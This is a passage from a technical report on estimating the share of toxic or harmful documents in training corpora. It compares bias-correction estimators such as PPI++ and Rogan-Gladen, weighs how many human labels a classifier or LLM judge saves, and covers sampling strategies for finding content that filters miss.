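Counting whole documents makes the weight easier to understand. At the large sample's rate of 6.3%, 2,000 documents would include 126 flagged ones, but the human-labeled sample has only 120. Because it has six fewer flagged documents by chance, it probably has fewer toxic ones too. The methods give different estimates of how many toxic documents are missing.

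PPI adds one toxic document for each of the six missing flags, which makes 106 in 2,000, or 5.3%. But only 58.3% of the flagged documents in the sample are toxic, along with 1.6% of the unflagged ones. Replacing six unflagged documents with flagged ones should therefore add about 6 × (0.583 − 0.016) = 3.4 toxic documents. That makes 103.4, or 5.2%, which is the PPI++ estimate. An auditor can get the same result directly from these two shares: 6.3% × 0.583 + 93.7% × 0.016 = 5.2%.

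The Rogan-Gladen estimator attributes the whole shortage of flags to a shortage of toxic documents. Replacing a harmless document with a toxic one adds only 0.674 flags on average, so six more flags would require 8.9 more toxic documents. This brings the estimate to 108.9 toxic documents, or 5.4%. But a random sample can also be short of flags because it contains fewer of the harmless documents that the classifier wrongly flags. The estimator doesn't account for this, so its result depends heavily on which documents happen to be sampled.

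The variance rises equally fast on both sides of the best weight. In the example, a weight of 1.13, twice the best one, gives the same margin of error as using no classifier, and a larger weight gives a wider one. PPI uses a weight of 1, so with a very large N it improves on the human labels alone only if the best weight is above 0.5. The Rogan-Gladen estimator improves on them only if the squared correlation between the human and classifier labels is above 0.5, and in the example it is 0.38.

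The four estimates differ by less than half a point, so they are compatible. An auditor should still choose the method before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer who wanted a low figure could report the lowest one.

### When the choice of method matters

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in theory, in simulations and on human votes about chatbot answers. They prove that, with yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ has a lower variance than PPI for any imperfect judge, and PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator. They also prove that no other standard estimator can have a lower variance than PPI++ in this setting without further information about the documents.

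How much this matters depends on the classifier and on how common toxic text is. The table gives 95% margins, in percentage points, for 2,000 human labels and a very large N. The better classifier is the one from the invented corpus, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| Method | Example classifier, 5% toxic | Better classifier, 5% toxic | Better classifier, 0.1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
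| Human labels alone | ±0.96 | ±0.96 | ±0.14 |
| PPI++ | ±0.75 | ±0.50 | ±0.13 |
| PPI | ±0.88 | ±0.53 | ±0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±1.2 | ±0.58 | ±0.49 |

With a good classifier and fairly common toxic text, all three corrections nearly halve the margin. In the invented corpus, where one document in a thousand is toxic, PPI more than triples the margin because the number of false alarms, at a 1% rate, varies much more from sample to sample than the number of toxic documents. PPI++ avoids this by lowering the classifier's weight to 0.08, but then the classifier contributes almost nothing. The margins for this corpus are rough, because a sample of 2,000 documents would contain about two toxic ones.

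Chen and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern with weaker judges. They used 2,000 items with 20 to 200 human labels, and judges whose recall and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) were between 60% and 80%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. When recall and specificity were both 60% (J = 0.2), Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. With 20 labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased, because recall might be estimated from about three positive items.

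For the real votes, the team took three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and another model. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random 10% of the human votes served as the labeled sample. Over 1,000 random draws, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

- 27–30 percentage points for PPI++
- 35–44 points for PPI
- 76–96 points for the Rogan-Gladen estimator

The uncorrected judges were worse than any of these. In some comparisons, their intervals never contained the true win rate.

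The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human votes alone. For 41 to 49 votes and a win rate near 50%, the textbook formula gives a 90% interval about 23–26 points wide, narrower than any of the corrected ones. The judges therefore seem to have added nothing to the human votes on these data, which is unsurprising because J was only about 0.14 in half of the pairings. The experiment is good evidence for preferring PPI++ to the other corrections, but not for using a judge this weak. Fiedler (2026) similarly concludes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that when J is low, the right response is often to treat every estimate with more caution rather than to switch methods.

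A practical advantage of the Rogan-Gladen estimator is that an auditor can take recall and false positive rate from an earlier study, provided they haven't changed, because they describe the classifier rather than one corpus. PPI and PPI++ need new human labels from each corpus.

PPI++ is also no longer the best possible method when the classifier gives a score instead of a yes or no. It uses a single weight, which works best when the toxic share rises evenly with the score, but the share might barely change between 0.1 and 0.5 and then jump. An auditor can instead estimate the toxic share separately in each band of scores. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of ratings with three levels, all the corrections did equally well when the true average rose evenly from one level to the next. When it jumped at the top level, they all remained valid, but separate averages for each level gave narrower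 intervals than PPI++.

### Samples with unequal probabilities

An auditor may want people to read more of the flagged documents than a simple random sample would contain. This is allowed as long as every document has a known chance of selection above zero. If document i has probability πᵢ of going to a human reader, its corrected label is

corrected label = fᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Rᵢ is 1 if people labeled the document, which happens with probability πᵢ, and 0 if they didn't. A document that people didn't label keeps the classifier's label, fᵢ. For one they did label, the formula adds the classifier's error, Yᵢ − fᵢ, multiplied by 1/πᵢ, the number of documents that this one represents. Rᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, so the classifier's label cancels, as with PPI, and the corrected label averages fᵢ + Yᵢ − fᵢ = Yᵢ.

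Suppose the corpus has a million documents, of which the classifier flags 63,000. People label 1,000 of the flagged documents and 1,000 of the others. Each flagged document they read represents 63 documents, and each unflagged one represents 937. They find that 417 of the flagged documents are harmless and 16 of the unflagged ones are toxic. The estimated number of toxic documents is

63,000 − 417 × 63 + 16 × 937 = 51,721

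or 5.2% of the corpus. Ignoring the selection probabilities would give 599 toxic documents among the 2,000, or 30%. Reading only flagged documents would give 3.7%, because the misses would have no chance of appearing in the sample.

The margin is ±0.75 points, the same as for PPI++ with a simple random sample. Reading many more flagged documents has not narrowed it, because about 93% of the variance comes from the unflagged ones. Each of the 16 misses adds 937 documents to the estimated total, so finding 12 or 20 misses instead would lower or raise the estimate by almost 0.4 points.

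### Regressions on classifier labels

Auditors often want to know how toxicity varies with a document's source, date or dialect. They could run a regression with the classifier's label as the outcome, but the classifier's errors may also vary with these properties. In the earlier example of two equally toxic groups of writers, a regression on the flags would show a difference of almost four points, and the size of the corpus would make this false difference look highly significant.

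Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, solve this with a method called design-based supervised learning. It works as follows:

1. Choose documents for human labeling with known probabilities.
2. Divide the corpus into parts, such as five. For each part, train a model on the human-labeled documents in the other parts to predict the human label from the classifier's label and other properties of the document.
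3. Compute a corrected label for every document with the formula above, using the model's prediction in place of fᵢ.
4. Run the regression on the corrected labels.

In the two-group example, with the classifier's own labels as the predictions, the corrections would on average lower group A's estimated share from 2.78% to the true 1%, and group B's from 6.74% to 1%. Individual corrected labels can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. With the probabilities from the million-document example, a toxic document that the classifier missed would get a label of 937, and a harmless one that it flagged would get −62. Corrected labels make sense only as averages, so they can't be used to decide which documents to remove.

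In this method, the auditor sets each document's probability of receiving a human label. As a result, the prediction model can be wrong in any way without biasing the result in large samples, and better predictions only make the intervals narrower. Many related methods have to estimate these probabilities, and can go wrong if the estimates are poor.

Egami and colleagues show in a simulation that high classifier accuracy does not guarantee valid estimates. When the labels were 90% accurate, the regression's 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They then compared methods on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained coders had sorted by topic. The regression related whether a bill was about the economy to its sponsor's party, chamber and ideology. GPT-3 labeled the topics with 68% accuracy when half of the bills were about the economy, and 90% when a tenth were,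 though always answering no would also have been 90% accurate in the second case. Only the new method and the human labels alone gave both low bias and valid intervals. On the evenly divided bills, the new method's typical error was 14% smaller than with human labels alone, and 31% smaller when GPT-3 was given five examples.

The team also estimated simple shares in 17 other datasets. In one with 500 texts labeled for toxicity, the language model Flan-UL2 was only 56.6% accurate, and its raw estimate of the toxic share was off by 34.8 points. With 100 human labels, the correction removed this bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true share 94.8% of the time. But the typical error was 4.9 points, only slightly below the 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone. On a misinformation dataset, where the model was 77.6% accurate, the correction reduced the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.3.

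Removing bias can add enough variance to make an estimate's typical error larger. On the congressional bills, using the trained model's predictions without the correction step gave smaller typical errors than the full method, but the confidence intervals were unreliable. Egami and colleagues accept that skipping the correction may be better for someone who needs only a single best guess. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared design-based supervised learning with PPI at sample sizes common in applied research, and found that choosing between such methods also involves a tradeoff between bias and variance. An audit that has to publish a margin of error should prioritize valid intervals over smaller typical errors.

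## How many human labels does a classifier save?

In the 2,000-document example, PPI++ narrowed the margin from ±0.96 to ±0.75 points. Without the classifier, people would have to label about 3,240 documents to get the same margin. The sample efficiency factor expresses this gain as a ratio:

factor = variance with human labels alone / variance with the classifier

Variance shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, so a factor of 1.6 means that 2,000 labels do the work of about 3,200.

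The factor has a ceiling, which follows from the variance of PPI++. With a very large N, the best weight is Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), and putting it into the variance formula gives

variance = [Var(Y) − Cov(Y, f)²/Var(f)]/n = Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the human and classifier labels. The human labels alone have a variance of Var(Y)/n, so

factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, ρ² is 0.032² / (0.0475 × 0.0564) = 0.38, and the factor is 1.6. The squared correlation is also the share of labels saved, so about 1,240 labels with the classifier are as good as 2,000 without it.

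| Correlation | Share of labels saved | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 10.3 |

Scoring more documents raises the factor toward this ceiling. In the example, the factor is 1.53 with 20,000 scored documents and would be 1.62 with an unlimited number.

No unbiased estimator has lower variance than PPI++ at its best weight when the labels are yes or no, so a different formula would not save more labels either. Dorner and colleagues prove this with the Cramér-Rao bound, the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can have when certain quantities are unknown. Here the unknowns are the true share, the recall and the false positive rate, and the bound equals the variance of PPI++. The proof assumes that people label a simple random sample and that the estimator uses nothing about a document except its labels. Most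 attempts to save more labels drop one of these assumptions.

### Why high agreement guarantees no saving

A classifier that flags nothing agrees with people on 99.9% of the invented corpus, but it saves no human labels, because its output never varies and so can't correlate with anything. A classifier that flags one document in a thousand at random agrees with people on 99.8% and, on average, flags the right number of documents. It saves no human labels either, because the auditor doesn't know that the number is right, and checking it takes as many human labels as estimating the toxic share directly. Dorner and colleagues prove that a classifier that saves no human labels exists for every level of agreement from 50% to just under 100%.

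Agreement is more informative when both labels are common. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge 39,716 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. The model agreed with 68.3% of the votes. If the votes split evenly and the model erred equally in both directions, the correlation between its judgments and the votes would be 2 × 0.683 − 1 = 0.37. The factor would then be 1.16, and the model would save 13% of the labels.

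Dorner and colleagues suggest averaging recall and specificity instead, which amounts to using Youden's J. They show that ρ² lies between 4π(1 − π)J² and J, where π is the true share of positive items. When half of the items are positive, the lower limit is J², so a high J guarantees a high ρ². In the invented corpus, J is 0.89 but the limits are 0.003 and 0.89, so knowing J barely narrows the range of possible values for ρ².

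### A judge no more accurate than the model

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues concerns new models that may be better than the models judging them. Suppose a model answers questions, and a judge marks each answer right or wrong. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 2.

Their proof takes several pages of calculus, but recall and precision give a shorter argument. Treat wrong answers as the thing the judge is trying to find. The judge's errors are the wrong answers it misses plus its false alarms, and the model's errors are the wrong answers the judge misses plus those it catches. If the judge makes at least as many errors as the model, it must have at least as many false alarms as catches, so its precision is 50% or less. The squared correlation can be written as

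ρ² = recall × precision × (1 − q/recall)² / [(1 − π)(1 − q)]

where q is the share the judge flags and π is the true share of wrong answers. Since q/recall equals π/precision, it is at least as large as both q and π. The last part of the formula is therefore at most 1 for any judge that flags wrong answers more often than right ones. So ρ² can't exceed recall × precision, which is at most 0.5 here, and the factor can't exceed 2.

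Shared errors can make the limit much tighter. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the new model correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some the judge would get wrong. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge would have given the same wrong answer, so the judge accepts all of the model's mistakes and rejects only correct answers. Dorner and colleagues show that the factor is then at most 1.125.

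They also calculated the best possible factor on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the judges were leading models from 2024, and their own answers served as the answer key. The factor stayed below 2, and often well below, except when these models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, the factor with GPT-4 as the judge came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so the same limit applies if both improve equally.

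The theorem has little bearing on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The limit also rises gradually as the judge becomes more accurate than the model. If the judge makes ε errors for each error by the model, with ε below 1, the limit is 2/ε, so a tenfold saving requires a judge that makes at most one error for every five by the model.

### What this means for a data audit

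Dorner and colleagues do not discuss training data, but their theorem also applies to it if we count a clean document as a right answer and a harmful one as a wrong answer. The limit of 2 then holds whenever the classifier makes at least as many errors as there are harmful documents, that is, when at most half of its flags are right. In the 2,000-document example, the classifier makes 80 errors, slightly fewer than the 100 toxic documents, so the limit of 2 does not apply. The limit for this classifier is 2.5, and its actual factor is 1.6.

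In the invented corpus, the classifier makes about 10 million errors and there are only a million toxic documents. Its factor is also far below 2. When both the harmful share and the flagged share are small, the last part of the formula above is close to 1, so

ρ² ≈ recall × precision

For the invented corpus this is 0.9 × 0.083 = 0.074, which gives a factor of 1.08, so 2,000 human labels with the classifier are equivalent to about 2,160 without it. If the English Apertus classifier had equal miss and false-alarm rates, its recall would be 80% and its precision 0.4%, and 2,000 labels would be equivalent to about 2,006.

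A classifier saves even fewer human labels if the corpus has already been filtered. A second classifier whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the filter's finds 54% of the remaining toxic documents, but only 0.9% of the documents it flags are toxic. It reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1.005, or about 0.5%.

On the original corpus, a classifier with 90% recall would halve the number of human labels needed only if its false positive rate fell from 1% to about 0.07%. Cutting the number to a tenth would take roughly 95% recall and 95% precision, which allows one false alarm per 20,000 harmless documents.

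### Probability scores instead of yes-or-no labels

A classifier's yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a document that barely crosses the threshold from one that is almost certainly toxic. Suppose that, of the 10.89 million flagged documents in the invented corpus, one million have very high scores and 700,000 of these are toxic. The other 9.89 million contain the remaining 200,000 toxic documents that the classifier caught. If the auditor scores each document by the toxic share of its group (0.70 for very high scores, 0.02 for other flagged documents and 0.0001 for unflagged documents), ρ² rises from 0.07 to 0.49 and the factor from 1.08 to 1.97.

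A stricter threshold achieves nearly all of this gain. Flagging only the million highest-scoring documents gives 70% recall and 70% precision, which reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of about 1.96. A filter may need high recall and be able to tolerate many false alarms, but a threshold chosen for that purpose wastes most of the classifier's value in an audit.

Dorner and colleagues tested probability scores on MMLU with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. They scored each answer by the probability the judge gave it, rather than marking it right or wrong. This raised the factor for every model they evaluated. The factor slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. It stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. Dorner and colleagues also prove that the limit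 of 2 holds for PPI++ with scores, under a similar condition on the judge's accuracy.

### Sampling within score bands

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, sort the items into groups, called strata, before anyone labels them. In their experiments on real data, the strata were ten bands of the classifier's score. The method works as follows:

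1. Draw a fixed number of items from each stratum for people to label.
2. Apply PPI++ within each stratum, with a separate weight for each.
3. Average the results in proportion to the strata's sizes.

In one test, the method estimated how often a summary was fully supported by its source document. With 300 human ratings, it was about as precise as 600 human ratings used alone. On images of galaxies, it made the confidence intervals up to 35% narrower than human labels alone did, compared with 25% for ordinary PPI++. Narrowing an interval by 35% with human labels alone would take about 2.4 times as many labels.

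PPI++ makes up for a random sample that happens to contain too few or too many flagged documents. An auditor can instead prevent this imbalance by drawing flagged and unflagged documents in their true proportions. In the 2,000-document example, averaging the human labels from such a sample would again give a margin of ±0.75 points, so the gain does not require the correction.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the two effects separately. They used three sets of human preferences between chatbot answers, scored by Mistral and Qwen models, and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. Sampling evenly across ten score bands and averaging the human labels gave factors of 1.07 to 1.62 on the preference data. After that, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels,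 reduced the squared error by another 1.0–5.3%. They recommend starting with this simple design and adding a correction only if it proves useful.

Labels are more useful in strata where people's answers vary more. The best allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels. In the 2,000-document example, this means labeling about 400 flagged and 1,600 unflagged documents, which reduces the margin to ±0.65 points. The factor is then 2.2, above the ceiling of 1.6 for a simple random sample. The possible gain is larger for rare content, but it depends on misses so rare that a small sample may not contain any.

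The auditor doesn't know these standard deviations in advance and may have to guess them from the classifier's confidence. When Liu and colleagues did this for the 19 question-answering systems, the squared error fell for 13 of them, by up to 50%, and rose for the other six, by up to 72%. In one failure, the classifier gave scores near 1 to a band in which only 77% of the answers were supported. Because those scores indicated near certainty, the rule cut the band's labels from 25 to five. Making the classifier's probabilities less extreme reduced the error in 20 of 27 comparisons.

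### Choosing individual documents to label

Active methods pick items for people to label, favoring those the classifier seems uncertain about, and then correct for the items' unequal probabilities of being picked. Liu and colleagues tested two such methods, ASI and RobustASI, on the same 19 systems. RobustASI first has people label a small pilot sample to learn where the classifier errs. On 18 systems, it beat a version of itself that picked items with equal probability. But it beat plain sampling within score bands on only four systems, and ASI did so on seven.

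Active methods can also use more labels than planned or report too little uncertainty. RobustASI controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded its label budget in about 48% of runs. Liu and colleagues also tried a design that used a pilot to help decide how many labels each score band should get. It had a lower squared error than a design based on scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time. The design might be acceptable for a best guess, but not for an audit that publishes a margin of error.

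### Specialized classifiers

The largest savings in these experiments came from classifiers built for one task. For the question-answering systems, Liu and colleagues sampled within bands of scores from AutoAIS, a classifier that checks whether a passage supports an answer. This gave savings factors of about 1.5 to 3, compared with at most 1.62 for the general-purpose judges. The classifier's training may not be the only reason for the difference, because the tasks also differed, and whether a passage supports an answer is a narrower question than which of two answers people prefer.

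Dorner and colleagues note that a specialized evaluator could get around their limit, because it can be more accurate at judging than the model is at answering. A toxicity classifier trained on labels from the audited corpus might also get around it, as long as the auditor measures the classifier's errors on separate labels or uses cross-fitting. For rare content, though, even a specialized classifier needs very high precision to save many labels.

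### When there are very few labels

All the PPI++ factors above assume that the auditor knows the best weight. With few labels, the estimated weight can be so far off that using the classifier increases the error. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, estimated how often language models refuse requests, using over 50,000 human-annotated answers. For some models, PPI++ had about 30% less error than the human labels alone, but for others it had up to 20% more.

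They trace the problem to classifiers whose labels vary little, because dividing by a small variance magnifies any error in the covariance. This usually happens with rare content, where the classifier flags few documents. Their remedy, Ridge-PPI, adds a constant to the variance before dividing, which pulls the weight toward zero. In one case, Ridge-PPI had about 10% less error than human labels alone, while PPI++ had 20% more. The gains were largest at around 20 labels and shrank as the number of labels grew.

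*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the labels follow a bell curve, PPI++ gives a better estimate than the human labels alone only when the correlation between the classifier's labels and the human labels is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. With cross-fitting, the threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2). For 20 human labels, the two thresholds are 0.24 and 0.35.

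The bell-curve rule is far too optimistic for rare yes-or-no labels. Mani and colleagues also give an exact formula for any kind of data, with cross-fitting. Under that formula, the classifier in the 2,000-document example begins to help at about 80 labels, compared with about 10 under the rule. For the invented corpus, it begins to help at about 2,400 labels under the formula and about 30 under the rule. An auditor who labeled 2,000 documents from that corpus would therefore do slightly better by ignoring the classifier than by using PPI++ with an estimated weight.

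If the auditor estimates the weight from the same labels and then treats it as fixed, the computed interval is always narrower than the one from the human labels alone, even when the true error is larger. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein-structure data with a correlation of 0.81. With 20 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value 87% of the time. Cross-fitting avoids this false precision, but the auditor still needs outside evidence that the classifier is good enough to use, such as its record on similar text.

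*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb based on simulations of small AI evaluations. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if ρ² is below 0.2. A ρ² of 0.4 reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1.7. The accompanying software does not report a result with fewer than 15 human labels, and it reduces the PPI++ weight when labels are scarce. By these rules, the classifier in the 2,000-document example (ρ² = 0.38) is borderline, and the classifier in the invented corpus (ρ² = 0.07) is not worth using.

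Sampling within score bands avoids estimating a weight, but the bands must not be too narrow. With 100 labels on one of the preference datasets, Liu and colleagues' usual design produced 40 strata, 30 of which received only two labels each. Halving the number of bands lowered the error.

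## How can an audit find rare content that the classifier misses?

To correct a classifier's figures, an auditor needs to know how much it misses. In the invented corpus, misses are hard to find because only 100,000 of the 989 million unflagged documents are toxic, or about one in 9,900. Some auditors avoid the problem by checking only flagged documents.

### Checking only flagged documents

Reading a random sample of flagged documents measures precision but not recall, because the sample can't include documents the classifier missed. In the invented corpus, people would find that about 8.3% of the sampled documents are toxic, so the auditor could estimate that the 10.89 million flagged documents include about 900,000 toxic ones. The estimate would be the same whether the classifier had missed 100,000 toxic documents, for a recall of 90%, or 8.1 million, for a recall of 10%.

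In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a classifier called SafeLM to rate web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). They treated a rating of 3 or more as harmful, which covered 4.7% of the distinct documents. They then audited the harmful group by having Claude Opus 4.6 rate samples of it again. Of 975 documents that SafeLM had rated severe, Claude agreed on 2.7% and rated 61% as benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, spam, source code and safety data sheets.

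These percentages measure agreement with Claude rather than with people, and Claude may use a stricter definition of "severe". That is less likely to explain the 61%, since a domain registration record is harmless by almost any standard.

Claude also rated 1,000 documents that SafeLM had scored 3 or 4, and raised only three of them to severe. SafeLM therefore rarely underestimated severity within the flagged group. But Minder and colleagues point out that the audit does not measure misses below the threshold, where 95.3% of the documents are.

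By a rough calculation, severe documents in the flagged group make up about 0.038% of the corpus. SafeLM rated 1.0% of documents as severe, and 2.7% of those actually were, which is 0.027% of the corpus. It rated another 3.7% as 3 or 4, and three in 1,000 of those were severe, which adds 0.011%. The audit results are consistent with one in 100,000 unflagged documents being severe, but also with one in 1,000. The flagged group contains about 98% of all severe documents in the first case and only 29% in the second.

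The low precision mattered little for the team's own purpose, which was to add short ethical comments to harmful documents rather than delete them. A false alarm only put an unnecessary comment on harmless text, so the team chose a low threshold.

### A filter that lets most documents through unchecked

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter meant to keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms that Llama 3.3 extracted from 15,231 research papers on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training set. The stricter version of the filter removes all the rest, while the milder version uses a classifier to decide which of them to remove.

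The list let through 91.58% of about 410 million documents, or some 375 million, with no further check. If one in 10,000 of these contained unwanted material, the model would still train on 37,500 such documents.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the list has a recall of 98%, but their test set can't establish this for web pages. It has 10,809 relevant documents:

- 2,444 are research papers from the same collection that supplied the terms.
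- 7,338 are versions of such papers that a language model rewrote as lectures, articles or exams.
- 1,027 are web pages that Llama judged to be relevant.

Llama had labeled only web pages that the list had already caught, so the list's recall on them is necessarily 100%. This matches the published figures exactly: recall is 98.02% on the first two groups, and adding these 1,027 pages raises it to 98.21%, the figure for the whole set. The list could miss a web page that described a dangerous method in everyday words, and the test would not detect the error.

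The trained models provide better evidence that the filter worked. On multiple-choice questions about the unwanted topics, chosen to rule out shortcuts, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the model with the stricter filter scored 35.4%. The filter must have removed much of the relevant text, although we can't tell from the scores how many relevant documents remained.

Even a small amount of missed content could matter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from short French phrases in English documents. They warn that models may learn from just a few examples that a filter has mislabeled. In their own experiments filtering out medical text, however, even a poor classifier was highly effective if they lowered its threshold and trained the model with enough computing power.

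### The rule of three

A random sample of the unflagged documents puts a limit on the misses even if people find none. If a share p of the documents is toxic, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the toxic share were larger than 3/n, a sample with no toxic documents would turn up less than 5% of the time. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, requires a random sample and correct labels. If people find one toxic document, the 3 becomes 4.7, and if they find two, it becomes 6.3.

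Suppose people label 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged documents from the invented corpus. They should find about 83 toxic documents in the flagged sample, which gives an estimate of 900,000 toxic documents in the flagged group, with a margin of about ±190,000. The unflagged sample has a 90% chance of containing no toxic documents. In that case, the upper limit on missed toxic documents is 0.3% of the 989 million unflagged documents, or about 3 million, which is thirty times the true number. The classifier's recall is 90%, but the auditor could rule out only values below about 23%.

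Finding a miss would not improve the estimate much. Each unflagged document in the sample represents 989,000 others, so a single toxic one would raise the estimate to 989,000 misses. With 1,000 labels, the estimate is either zero or at least ten times too high.

The same formula gives the number of labels needed to find a miss. If one in 9,900 unflagged documents is toxic, people must label about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding a toxic one. At a minute per document, that would take one person about three months of full-time work. The table shows what the auditor could conclude from samples of different sizes if people found nothing toxic in them.

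| Unflagged documents labeled | Upper limit on misses | Lowest recall not ruled out | Chance of finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 million | 23% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 990,000 | 48% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 296,000 | 75% | 36% |
| 30,000 | 99,000 | 90% | 5% |

The third column treats the count of 900,000 toxic documents in the flagged group as known. In the last row, the limit is slightly below the true number of misses, so the auditor's statement would be false. At a 95% confidence level, this happens about 5% of the time.

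### Sampling by score

Auditors can try to find more harmful documents by sampling those with high scores more often. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of all views go to content that breaks a given rule. The steps are:

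1. Multiply each item's number of views by its risk score from Pinterest's safety classifiers, after adding a tiny constant to the score. The constant gives every item some chance of selection.
2. Draw a random sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to this product. The samples for three example policies have 10,000 to 100,000 items a day.
3. Have a large language model label each sampled item.
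4. Divide each item's views by its selection probability p, and compute

estimated share = sum of (views × label / p) / sum of (views / p)

Here the label is 1 for an item that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p corrects for sampling high-scoring items more often, as in the earlier method for samples with unequal probabilities. A bad risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

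Dobi and colleagues tested this on 300,000 simulated items, of which 0.5% broke the rule, using 10,000 labels. Using the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, which would need about 3.4 times as many labels to match that width. When the team made the scores much worse at separating violations from other items, the estimate stayed accurate, but the interval grew by 63% and was only about 12% narrower than without scores.

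Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. When the team raised the scores to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary scores. A few items with low scores had such small selection probabilities that they dominated the estimate whenever they appeared in the sample.

In daily use, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone would have produced. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't compare its estimates with their own.

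The weighting corrects for how the system chooses items, but not for the language model's labeling errors. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of all other views. The measured share would be 0.19%, almost twice the true value, and about half of the positive labels would be false. Pinterest therefore adjusts its prompts to keep false positives low and has people label a random subset of each sample. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the Rogan-Gladen formula once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share.

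False alarms are an even greater problem when an auditor is looking for misses. If the same language model labeled all the unflagged documents in the invented corpus, its raw count of toxic ones would be about eleven times too high.

The model could still reduce the amount of human reading. In a random sample of 30,000 unflagged documents, it would flag about 33, of which about three would be toxic. People could check those 33 instead of reading all 30,000. But they would not see the toxic documents that the model misses, which could be most of them if it makes the same mistakes as the filter. The rule of three would then apply only to the kinds of toxic document that the model can recognize.

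### Harmful documents with low scores

Sampling by score mostly finds more of the harmful documents that the classifier already recognizes. Suppose the classifier gives every flagged document in the invented corpus a score of 0.9 and every unflagged one 0.01. An auditor who draws 2,000 documents in proportion to their scores will get about 1,000 from each group.

This sample will contain about 83 toxic documents, compared with two in a simple random sample of the same size, but the classifier will have flagged nearly all of them. The chance of finding at least one toxic document that the classifier missed falls from 18% to 10%, because people read only half as many unflagged documents. The sixfold to elevenfold increases at Pinterest are therefore not evidence that the system finds more of the content that its risk scores miss.

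Scores are more useful for finding misses just below the threshold. In an earlier version of the example, politely worded documents made up about 67,000 of the 100,000 misses. Suppose the other 33,000 are all among the 40 million unflagged documents with the highest scores, while the polite ones are among the remaining 949 million. For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss in each group, people would need to label about 3,600 documents from the high-scoring group and about 42,000 from the low-scoring group. An auditor who read only the high-scoring group could easily conclude that all the misses were borderline cases.

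A second classifier can help if it makes different mistakes from the filter. The one in the earlier example, whose errors had a correlation of 0.4 with the filter's, flags 6 million of the documents that the filter doesn't, including 54,000 toxic ones. People would need to read only about 330 of these 6 million for a 95% chance of finding a toxic document, so they can collect examples of what the filter misses with little reading. The other 46,000 toxic documents are among the 983 million that neither classifier flags, and people would have to read about 64,000 of those for the same chance of finding one.

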